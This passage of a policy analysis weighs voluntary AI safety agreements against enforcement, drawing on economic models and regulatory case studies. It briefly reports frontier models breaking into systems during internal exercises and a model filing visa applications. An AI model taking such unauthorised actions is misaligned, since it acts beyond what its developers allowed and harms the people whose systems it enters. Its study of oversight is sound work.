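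The company can also try to lower p by lobbying. If $5 million of lobbying cut the chance of the law from 50 to 10 per cent, the company would spend at most $15 million on lobbying and the programme together, instead of up to $50 million on the programme alone. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, models a polluter that lobbies the legislature and signs agreements that are not legally binding. He finds that a voluntary agreement never achieves the best outcome for society, but still does better than the pollution limit the legislature would pass, because lobbying distorts that limit too. Voluntary agreements should therefore be compared with the law a legislature would actually pass, which may be much worse than the law a regulator would write.

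An agreement with one government may also leave a company exposed to laws from others. If joining cuts the chance of a law from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, the company will pay only $30 million to join. American developers are in roughly this position, because a promise to the White House does not stop the states from legislating. A developer that must follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois anyway has less to gain from avoiding a federal law with similar requirements.

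Officials could also take a developer's product off the market without waiting for Congress. Fortune (2026) reported in August that, after imposing export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, the government worked with the company on security before letting the models return to the market. A 5 per cent chance of losing a product worth $2 billion has the same expected cost as a law that is certain to pass and would cost the company $100 million. This threat may explain developers' cooperation better than any bill does, though it is hard to know without seeing their internal discussions. The threat may not improve safety, though, because a company that fears officials' discretion has to guess what would satisfy them, whereas the regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model threatens a law with known contents.

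### Rivals that stay out

A law would usually apply to the whole industry, so a company can benefit when its rivals' promises prevent the law. Dawson and Segerson illustrate this free-rider problem with two identical companies. Each earns $100 and emits 10 units of pollution. Cutting emissions by x units costs a company x² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the companies do not make this cut voluntarily.

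Under the tax, each company would cut 2 units at a cost of $4 and pay $32 on the remaining 8, which leaves it with $64. If both join the voluntary programme, each cuts 2 units and keeps $96. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4 units, at a cost of $16, while the other cuts none.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A earns $96, B earns $96 | A earns $84, B earns $100 |
| A stays out | A earns $100, B earns $84 | A earns $64, B earns $64 |

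If A joins, B does better by staying out, because $100 is more than $96. But A still prefers joining alone to paying the tax, because $84 is more than $64. So exactly one company joins, and the programme meets its target. This wastes $8, because the companies earn $184 between them, compared with $192 before tax if both had cut equally. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern with many companies. Some participate, the rest free-ride, and the industry still reaches the target.

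This fairly hopeful result gets weaker as the target gets harder. If the regulator wants emissions down to 12 units, a company that joins alone has to cut 8 units, at a cost of $64. It keeps $36, the same as under the tax, so it gains nothing by joining alone, and nobody may join.

The result also depends on participants being able to make up for those who stay out. A factory can cut twice as much pollution to compensate for its neighbour, but a careful AI developer cannot compensate in the same way, because taking twice as much care with its own model does not stop a rival's model from breaking into a hospital's computers. If the public wants every frontier model to be safe, that goal is missed as soon as one important developer stays out.

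A government could respond by threatening to legislate unless every developer joins. In the example, with the original target, a company that refused would trigger the tax and earn $64 instead of $96, so free-riding would no longer pay. But a company that expected a rival to refuse would have no reason to join, and a foreign developer beyond the government's reach could block the agreement for all the others.

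Companies could also watch each other for free-riding. Dawson and Segerson mention the view that industry associations will find ways to stop it, but cite a European survey that found a great deal of it among smaller firms in trade-association agreements. AI developers also face a legal difficulty, because an arrangement may look more like a cartel the more effectively it holds rivals to a slower or costlier way of working. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

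### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models that developers choose to share, and has no statutory power to demand them. Testers in both countries therefore get access only when developers have their own reasons to give it.

The June order adds a more formal procedure for models with strong hacking abilities. It works in these steps, according to Mondaq:

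- A developer may submit a model for evaluation.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether the model crosses a classified threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model".
- If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the shorter period was a compromise between officials who worried about national security and those who opposed regulation. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. A developer can therefore learn that its model is dangerous and still release it on day 31, unless the government uses another power to stop it.

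The large developers welcomed these terms. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic calling the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", and OpenAI and Google reacted similarly. The threat model would predict their approval, because the programme burdens them little compared with the alternatives. But a developer that wanted the government's technical help would also have approved, so we cannot tell from the statements which motive mattered more.

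Three government departments, including the Treasury, had 60 days to turn the order into a detailed framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day, the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocacy organisations, asked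 President Trump to publish it. No news of its release seems to have followed.

Hacking tests should be kept secret because a published test could teach attackers something and developers could train their models to pass it. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Customers cannot reward a developer for keeping promises they have never read, so secrecy removes most of the reputational motive. A court also cannot easily use an unpublished framework to decide what counts as reasonable care.

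The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the assessments be checked by federally funded research centres, which already hold government contracts and do not depend on money from the developers. The paper also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. Without criteria, a company cannot tell whether it lost early access to a model for a good reason or because a rival had better connections.

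### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of control:

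- Internal controls monitor models in training and in use for dangers such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons, and prevent unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

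The Accord goes further than testing a finished model because it also covers training. Many of the 2026 break-ins happened during internal exercises, so the Accord is aimed at a real gap.

On paper, the Accord makes only a weak threat of legislation, suggesting that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would help police one another. Congress is considering a bill with many of the same elements, the FRONTIER Act, which gives the companies some reason to show that they can manage without it. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already have internal safety teams. To that extent, the Accord asks companies for something they were already doing, and agreeing required little change.

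The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and agreed on some dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others.

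The dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check. Anyone can ask a company on 1 January whether it has an auditor and who it is. The dates do less to ensure the quality of the audit, because a company could hire a firm on the last day of December and give it very little to examine.

### What became of the 2023 promises

The Accord resembles the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House created no way to check whether they did.

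In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept the eight commitments, using the companies' own published documents. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and gave a company one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence available by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

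The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had had the least time to keep its promises. No company showed that it had kept every promise.

The scores on each commitment are more informative than the ranking of companies. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies advertise their models' abilities anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because only they had agreements giving government testers direct access to their models. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies made no models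 that produce either and received credit because they had nothing to label. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the three best met two of the three indicators each. The study's summary gives an average of 17 per cent, while the main text gives 22.9 per cent. Only the lower figure fits the other results. If the remaining two companies met one indicator each, the total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

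A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. The companies never promised to publish evidence for most of their commitments, and a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this and add that some companies may lack the authority to reveal what they shared with governments or other companies. But some companies published evidence on each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger. The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

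The study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the rest. Joining early, or joining the association, may have made companies more careful, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. The Accord's signatories could still do this.

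Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The free-rider problem helps explain why such a pledge is hard to keep. A developer that pauses alone loses sales and researchers to its rivals. In Dawson and Segerson's example, the lone participant still meets the target and avoids the tax, but a lone pause leaves the rivals' models as dangerous as before. The pledge would be easier to keep if competitors had to pause under the same conditions, but one company's voluntary promise does not bind the others.

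### Auditors whom the company hires

The Accord relies mainly on external auditors to address the lack of checking in 2023, but the companies hire these auditors themselves. Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real, and a large experiment in India shows how much it can matter.

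*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat. The plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and send a report to the regulator. The system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Even so, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

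The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits and randomly put half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning.
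- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate its readings were.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

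The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants stood to lose the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The Accord, as Crowell & Moring and Desai describe it, includes none of the four changes. The company picks and pays the auditor, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's tests. California passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may keep out incompetent firms. But Gujarat certified its auditors too, and they still reported what the plants wanted. The small market for frontier audits could make matters worse, because an auditor that loses one of the six signatories as a client loses a sixth of the companies that have promised to hire an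 auditor.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Big technology companies' auditors may have more to lose from a scandal than a small engineering firm in Gujarat, and the companies may want the truth if they fear an accident more than a bad report. Judging whether an AI company's controls work is also harder than measuring pollution. This probably makes the conflict of interest worse, because an auditor who slants a judgement is harder to catch than one who invents a number.

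The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them a government could safely leave out. Of the four, repeating some of the tests would be the easiest to adopt for AI. CAISI already examines models and could rerun a random sample of each auditor's tests, if the companies agreed and the agency had the staff. The auditors would also need enough information. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data-storage company, told MeriTalk that they need records of the data used to train a model, how the model changed and what it did in use.

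Honest reports under the Accord would reproduce only part of what worked in Gujarat. There, the reports went to a regulator that could fine or close a plant and often penalized plants when it had evidence of violations. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

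## Escalation from persuasion to penalties

The pollution regulator in Gujarat could fine a factory or close it, but it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Many regulators deliberately hold back in this way, first trying to persuade a company to fix a problem and penalizing it only if it refuses. Escalation therefore combines voluntary engagement with compulsion, because a company may choose to cooperate at first but knows the regulator can penalize it if it stops. A regulator with the right powers can also penalize a company for ignoring a warning, before any harm occurs.

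### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, drew this approach as a pyramid. Their example has six layers, from the bottom up:

- persuasion
- a warning letter
- a civil fine
- criminal prosecution
- temporary closure or suspension of the company's licence
- permanent loss of the licence

The regulator starts with persuasion and climbs a layer each time the company fails to put things right. When the company reforms, the regulator forgives it and comes back down. The base is the widest layer because persuasion should make up most of the regulator's work.

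Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works as a first step because the regulator can escalate to severe sanctions, even if it hardly ever does. They cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War and concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the 5 per cent was credible.

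The regulator also needs measures between persuasion and its most severe penalty. An agency that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air will almost never do so, and the station's owners know that. The American federal government has a similar problem with frontier developers because it has few options between a request and an export ban. The EU AI Act has more steps, from requests for information to fines.

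Persuasion comes first partly because it takes less time than prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that inspectors who prosecute every violation in a mine will spend more time in court than in mines. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite, a criminologist, observed inspections of coal mines and nursing homes and often saw a manager take the inspector aside to point out a danger that head office would not pay to fix. The inspector could then be tough with head office.

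Companies' mixed motives are another reason to begin with persuasion. Braithwaite saw nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, because managers thought the improvements were right or simply because the law required them. Threats can insult such people and make them less willing to help. But companies that care only about money will exploit a regulator who never goes beyond persuasion. Officials can't reliably tell in advance which kind of company they face, so it makes sense to try persuasion first and escalate if it fails.

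There is less evidence that severe sanctions produce cooperation. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Grabosky and Braithwaite found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". The pattern fits their theory, but it would also appear if the agencies were too timid to act, and the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite later narrowed the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, arguing that violence at the top of a pyramid can backfire and citing evidence that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. That has little bearing on fines and licences, but it means a bigger threat does not always help.

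Ayres and Braithwaite propose another pyramid for whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If companies abuse this freedom, the state moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state ratifies them and enforces them if the company does not. The next level is ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and at the top level punishment is automatic. California's S.B. 53 resembles enforced self-regulation because developers write their own safety frameworks, though the state does not ratify them.

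### Scholz's enforcement game

Companies could take advantage of a regulator that starts with persuasion. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) works out when a company that cares only about its costs would still cooperate. In the paper's game, the regulator can be flexible, overlooking trivial breaches by a company that reduces harm in its own way, or strict, enforcing every rule to the letter. The company can comply in good faith or evade. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

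| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 3, regulator 3 | Company 1, regulator 4 |
| Company evades | Company 4, regulator 1 | Company 2, regulator 2 |

If the two meet only once, the company does better by evading whether or not the regulator is strict. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the regulator isn't strict, and 2 instead of 1 if it is. The regulator likewise does better by being strict whether or not the company evades. Both end up with 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

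If they keep meeting, the regulator can play tit for tat. It is flexible in the first round, and afterwards it is strict whenever the company evaded in the previous round. Let w be the value to the company today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A company that always complies gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − w) in total. One that always evades gets 4 once and 2 from then on. Complying is better if

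3/(1 − w) > 4 + 2w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 0.5.

The company could also evade every other round, getting 4, then 1, then 4. Each evasion would gain it 1 now and lose it 2 in the next round, so this benefits the company only if 2w is less than 1, the same threshold. Cooperation therefore holds only if the company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the regulator has to be just as patient.

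Scholz based his own figures partly on two Californian pollution cases. In one, a company and its regulator agreed on production changes that cost the company perhaps $2 million a year and cut emissions by an estimated 100 tons. In the other, the company installed legally required equipment after a legal battle, which probably cost it more than $3 million a year and cut emissions by at most 75 tons. Scholz made up the figures for one side exploiting the other. His payoffs are evenly spaced, like those in the table, so his threshold is also a half.

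The value of w depends on how heavily the company discounts future income and how likely it thinks another round is. Scholz took a 20 per cent cost of capital as typical of an industrial company. If rounds are a year apart and the game is almost certain to continue, this makes w about 0.8, which is well above the threshold.

### When there may be no next round

A frontier developer has less reason to expect the game to continue. If w would be 0.8 when the next round is certain, it falls below 0.5 once the company sees more than a 37.5 per cent chance that the relationship will end before that round. A change of government could end it. The companies made one set of promises to the Biden White House and a different set to the Trump White House, and an understanding that depends on one president's goodwill may not outlast his term. Officials who expect to leave soon also have a low w, and may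 prefer a popular crackdown to a patient relationship. A statute backed by a permanent agency would make the next round more certain.

Slow detection has a similar effect, because the regulator cannot respond to evasion it hasn't noticed. Scholz treats this as a longer round. If the regulator takes two years to detect what a company did, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it takes four years, w falls to about 0.41, which is too low for cooperation. One of the visa applications by Anthropic's model came to light after five months, which would be quick enough on these numbers, but a developer that meant to cheat would not have reported it.

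Fast model releases may matter more for the size of the temptation to evade than for the timing. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets a developer beat its rivals to market, which raises the payoff from exploiting a flexible regulator from 4 to 5. Evading every other round then yields 5 and 1, the same total of 6 as complying twice, but the larger payoff comes first. Tit for tat therefore fails however patient the developer is. If the regulator instead refused ever to be flexible again with a developer it had caught, the developer would cooperate as long as w was at least two thirds. However, Scholz notes that a company on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform.

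Some harms are too large to regulate through any version of this game. Tit for tat lets every company cheat once before the regulator responds, which in Scholz's example causes 50 tons of avoidable pollution. If the violation is releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, even one may be too many, and the disaster may leave no solvent company to punish in the next round. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a determined profit-maximiser that the regulator meets only once, and a catastrophe can reduce what would have been a long relationship to a single encounter. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object to gradual escalation on similar grounds, arguing that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper layers of the enforcement pyramid.

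Persuasion is a reasonable first response to a late report or a vague safety framework. But for the few acts that could cause a catastrophe, the law would need to set conditions that a developer must meet beforehand.

### Why companies comply when penalties are rare

According to *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and a violator it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply with environmental rules a significant part of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

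Winston Harrington argued in 1988 that a regulator can get more compliance from limited fines by watching past violators more closely. His model divides companies into a lightly watched group and a closely watched group. Suppose complying costs a company $100,000 a year and the largest fine the law allows is $150,000. A company in the lightly watched group has a 10 per cent chance of being inspected each year. If an inspector finds a violation, the company pays no fine but moves to the closely watched group. There it has a 50 per cent chance of being inspected each year and pays the full fine if an inspector finds a violation. If it passes an inspection, it returns to the lightly watched group.

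In the closely watched group, the expected fine is $75,000, which is $25,000 less than the cost of complying. But a company that complies has an even chance each year of returning to the lightly watched group, where it can violate for ten years on average before an inspector catches it. That is worth much more than $25,000, so the company complies only when closely watched. It spends an average of two years in the closely watched group for every ten in the lightly watched one, so it complies a sixth of the time without ever paying a fine. The agency inspects each company once every six years on average. If it spread those inspections evenly, the expected fine would be $25,000 a year and no company would comply.

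The agency can increase compliance by making it harder for the company to leave close watch. If only one clean inspection in five led to release, the company would spend half its time under close watch, and complying then would still be worthwhile if it valued next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's. If clean inspections never led to release, the company would violate and pay the fines, because that would cost less than complying. Harrington's scheme therefore needs forgiveness as much as Scholz's does.

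The scheme's success also depends on the regulator knowing what compliance costs each firm. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold when the regulator is unsure of these costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model in a laboratory, moving participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of people making imperfect calculations explained the difference.

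Heyes and Rickman suggest another explanation for the paradox, which is that an agency may tolerate some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. With a frontier developer, that could mean overlooking late paperwork if the company fixes a dangerous flaw. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), who studied paper mills, note that researchers outside economics emphasise social norms and company culture. In Norway the paradox largely disappears when minor and serious violations are considered separately. Minor violations are common and officials treat them lightly, while serious violations are rarer and carry a credible threat of harsh punishment.

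Harrington's scheme is most useful to an agency with many companies and few inspectors, so it is less useful for frontier AI, which has few developers. It also allows violations to continue until an inspector finds one, which makes it poorly suited to dangerous releases.

### Escalating fines for air pollution

The best estimates of what escalation achieves come from US air pollution regulation. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied the EPA's practice of labelling some plants "high priority violators", inspecting them more often and fining them more heavily. In an earlier working paper, they describe a Texas oil refinery that got the label in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When the refinery had a minor release in 2012, similar to several earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine because of the label.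 The refinery lost the label only after investing in pollution control twice.

The data cover nearly every plant in America's most polluting industries over seven years, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. Blundell and colleagues used plants' decisions about when to invest in cleaner equipment to infer how strongly the plants wanted to avoid fines, inspections and the label itself. They then simulated how the same plants would behave under other rules, since no experiment had given some plants escalating fines and others flat ones.

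Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. Keeping the damage at its actual level would require fines to rise by 519 per cent. Escalation does better because plants invest to avoid the label or to lose it, so few pay the highest fines. Apart from the fines, the label itself burdens a plant about as much as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, according to the working paper. In the paper's simulations, flat fines would leave nearly 23 times as many plants with the label and require 120 per cent more inspections. Making fines rise even more steeply would add little benefit.

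These estimates depend on how accurately the model describes plants' decisions, and the simulations impose each new set of rules whether or not regulators would choose it. The setting is also easier to regulate than frontier AI, since inspectors knew what to measure and plants had years to respond. More importantly, the study compares rising penalties with flat ones, so it supports the upper layers of the pyramid but doesn't test whether persuasion at the base helps.

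### Doubts about the pyramid in practice

*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls Ayres and Braithwaite's model arguably the most influential in regulatory enforcement in recent years. The whole pyramid has been praised more often than tested. In 2009 Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested it on large Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition and consumer regulator, and found mixed support. The results of such a test are hard to interpret because a responsive regulator is harshest with the companies that behave worst. If those companies still behave badly afterwards, the penalties may have failed, or the companies may have been difficult from the start (a selection effect).

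Braithwaite replies in *Responsive regulation*, a web page about the theory, by listing more recent studies that he considers favourable. One is a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which found the most consistent results where authorities combined several methods. This finding supports mixing persuasion with punishment, but it is weaker evidence about the order in which a regulator should use them.

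Baldwin and Black also doubt that a regulator can easily move back down the pyramid. A company that has just fought a prosecution may no longer trust the officials who now offer to talk. Ayres and Braithwaite's best reply is that regulators should escalate slowly, with plenty of warning, so that the company sees the penalty as fair. This may work for a factory that has months to repair a filter, but slow escalation is more dangerous when a developer plans to release its next model in a few weeks.

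Strict enforcement can also make companies resist. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in 1982 that punitive regulators encourage companies to share legal tactics for fighting back. Officials then write more rules to close loopholes, and companies look for new loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite think the American workplace-safety agency made this mistake by imposing frequent small fines, which annoyed companies without frightening them. They would keep severe penalties in the background and assume a company will act responsibly until it proves otherwise. They support this with experiments in which rewards and threats weakened people's motivation to behave well. But many of the participants were children and students, and a company's lawyers may react differently.

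Resistance could also lead frontier AI developers to search their own records less thoroughly, and regulators rely on those searches. The opposite danger is making empty threats. British water-pollution inspectors in the 1980s kept up the impression that prosecution would be terrible, although the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that this bluff would last long in countries where companies sue more readily. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports carries a similar risk because it named no penalty.

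### Capture and a seat for the public

Regulators can also fail to escalate because of capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribes, for example when an official hopes for a job in the industry or an agency needs the industry's support to protect its budget.

In Scholz's game, a small outside benefit can be enough to stop the regulator from being strict. In the table, the regulator gains 1 by being strict, whatever the company does. If flexibility brings it more than 1 in political support or career prospects, it does better by being flexible every time. The company can then evade and collect 4 in every round, so it has no reason to comply.

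Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage regulatory capture. Cooperation develops when the same officials deal with the same few companies for years, which also gives the companies more opportunity to win those officials over. Agencies can rotate inspectors or narrow their discretion, but both measures also make cooperation harder. The risk of capture is unusually high with frontier AI because there are so few developers and the people who understand the technology best often work for them.

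Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into dealings between the regulator and the company. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the two, and have the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In workplace safety, for example, a union representative would accompany the inspector, receive the report and be able to go to court if the inspector failed to act on a serious violation. Most Australian states had adopted something close to this by 1992. The right to go to court matters because a group that could only take part in negotiations would be unable to stop a bad deal.

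Companies can win over a public-interest group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want such groups to compete. Other groups should have enough information to expose a bad deal and take the seat from the group that agreed to it. Scholz warns of the opposite danger, that groups benefiting from regulation can press an agency so hard that it is always strict, which also ends cooperation.

Tripartism would be hard to apply to tests of models' hacking abilities because the results could help attackers. One compromise would be to let a few outside experts with security clearance see everything, while the public learned only whether the company had met its deadlines. This would weaken the competition between groups because rivals without clearance could not check the experts' work.

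### Silicon Valley Bank

A supervisor can have strong powers, find the right problems and still act too late. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. In April the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had identified weaknesses without making the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

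The bank had roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, to more than $211 billion. Late in 2021, supervisors issued six findings about its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. In 2022 they criticised its board and risk management and lowered its management rating. They then began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would have committed to fixing the problems. They were still working on it about seven months later, when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

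The supervisors had barely moved past the warning letter on Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, although the Federal Reserve could also issue binding orders and fines. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The bank also had little to lose by delaying, because its open findings carried no penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that a company will keep negotiating instead of complying if it loses nothing by waiting.

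Regulatory capture might explain the delay, since the bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, but such directors play no part in supervising banks. Excessive caution and a change of policy explain it at least as well. The review has two weaknesses. Barr favoured stricter supervision and attributed part of the failure to policies that predated him. The review also covered only one bank, chosen because it had failed, so it cannot show how often banks with many open findings recover without tougher action.

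Even so, an AI regulator that takes seven months to draft an informal agreement will usually be too late, because a developer can release a model within weeks of a worrying test. The regulator could instead announce that any serious finding will move up a layer after 30 days unless the company has fixed it. It could grant extensions to companies with good reasons for needing longer, but it should have to publish each extension and the reasons for it. Otherwise, extensions could become as routine as open findings were at Silicon Valley Bank.

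## Whether early engagement leads to less enforcement later

Researchers who ask whether early cooperation leads to less enforcement usually compare firms that joined a voluntary programme with firms that stayed out. This comparison can make a programme look effective even if it changes nothing, because careful firms may be more likely to join. Suppose an industry has 50 careful firms, each with a 2 per cent chance of violating the rules in a given year, and 50 careless firms, each with a 10 per cent chance. If 40 careful firms and 10 careless ones join a government programme that has no effect on behaviour, the expected violation rate is 3.6 per cent a year among members and 8.4 per cent among non-members.

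The 50 firms that joined can expect 40 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.8 violations a year, a rate of 3.6 per cent. The 50 that stayed out can expect 10 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.10 = 4.2 violations, a rate of 8.4 per cent. An official could truthfully announce that participants violate the rules less than half as often as other firms. But this gap is a selection effect, because it existed before anyone joined, and the rate for the whole industry is 6 per cent with or without the programme.

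Comparing the same firms before and after the programme helps. The joiners' rate was 3.6 per cent before the programme too, so it did not improve. But this method fails if the two groups' rates were already changing at different speeds. If the careful firms were going to halve their rate to 1 per cent anyway, the joiners' rate would fall from 3.6 to 2.8 per cent and the others' only from 8.4 to 8.2. The joiners' rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points more than the others', and the method would wrongly attribute that difference to the programme.

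Voluntary programmes can also attract firms with bad records, because a company that has just had a terrible year with its regulator has a strong reason to join. Its next year will probably be better whether or not it joins, because terrible years are unusual, but the programme then gets credit for the improvement.

### Pollution pledges and fewer inspections

That second kind of selection matters for the best study of whether joining a voluntary programme reduces enforcement, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008). It examines the 33/50 programme, which the EPA began in 1991. Companies made unenforceable pledges to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 accepted.

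The agency later pointed out that participants' releases fell by 59.3 per cent between 1990 and 1996, while those of non-participants fell by 42.9 per cent. This comparison misled the imaginary official above. Innes and Sam made a better comparison using records of 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 facilities between 1989 and 1995, including two years before the programme. They modelled which firms joined, then estimated how joining affected pollution, inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, such as violation notices and lawsuits.

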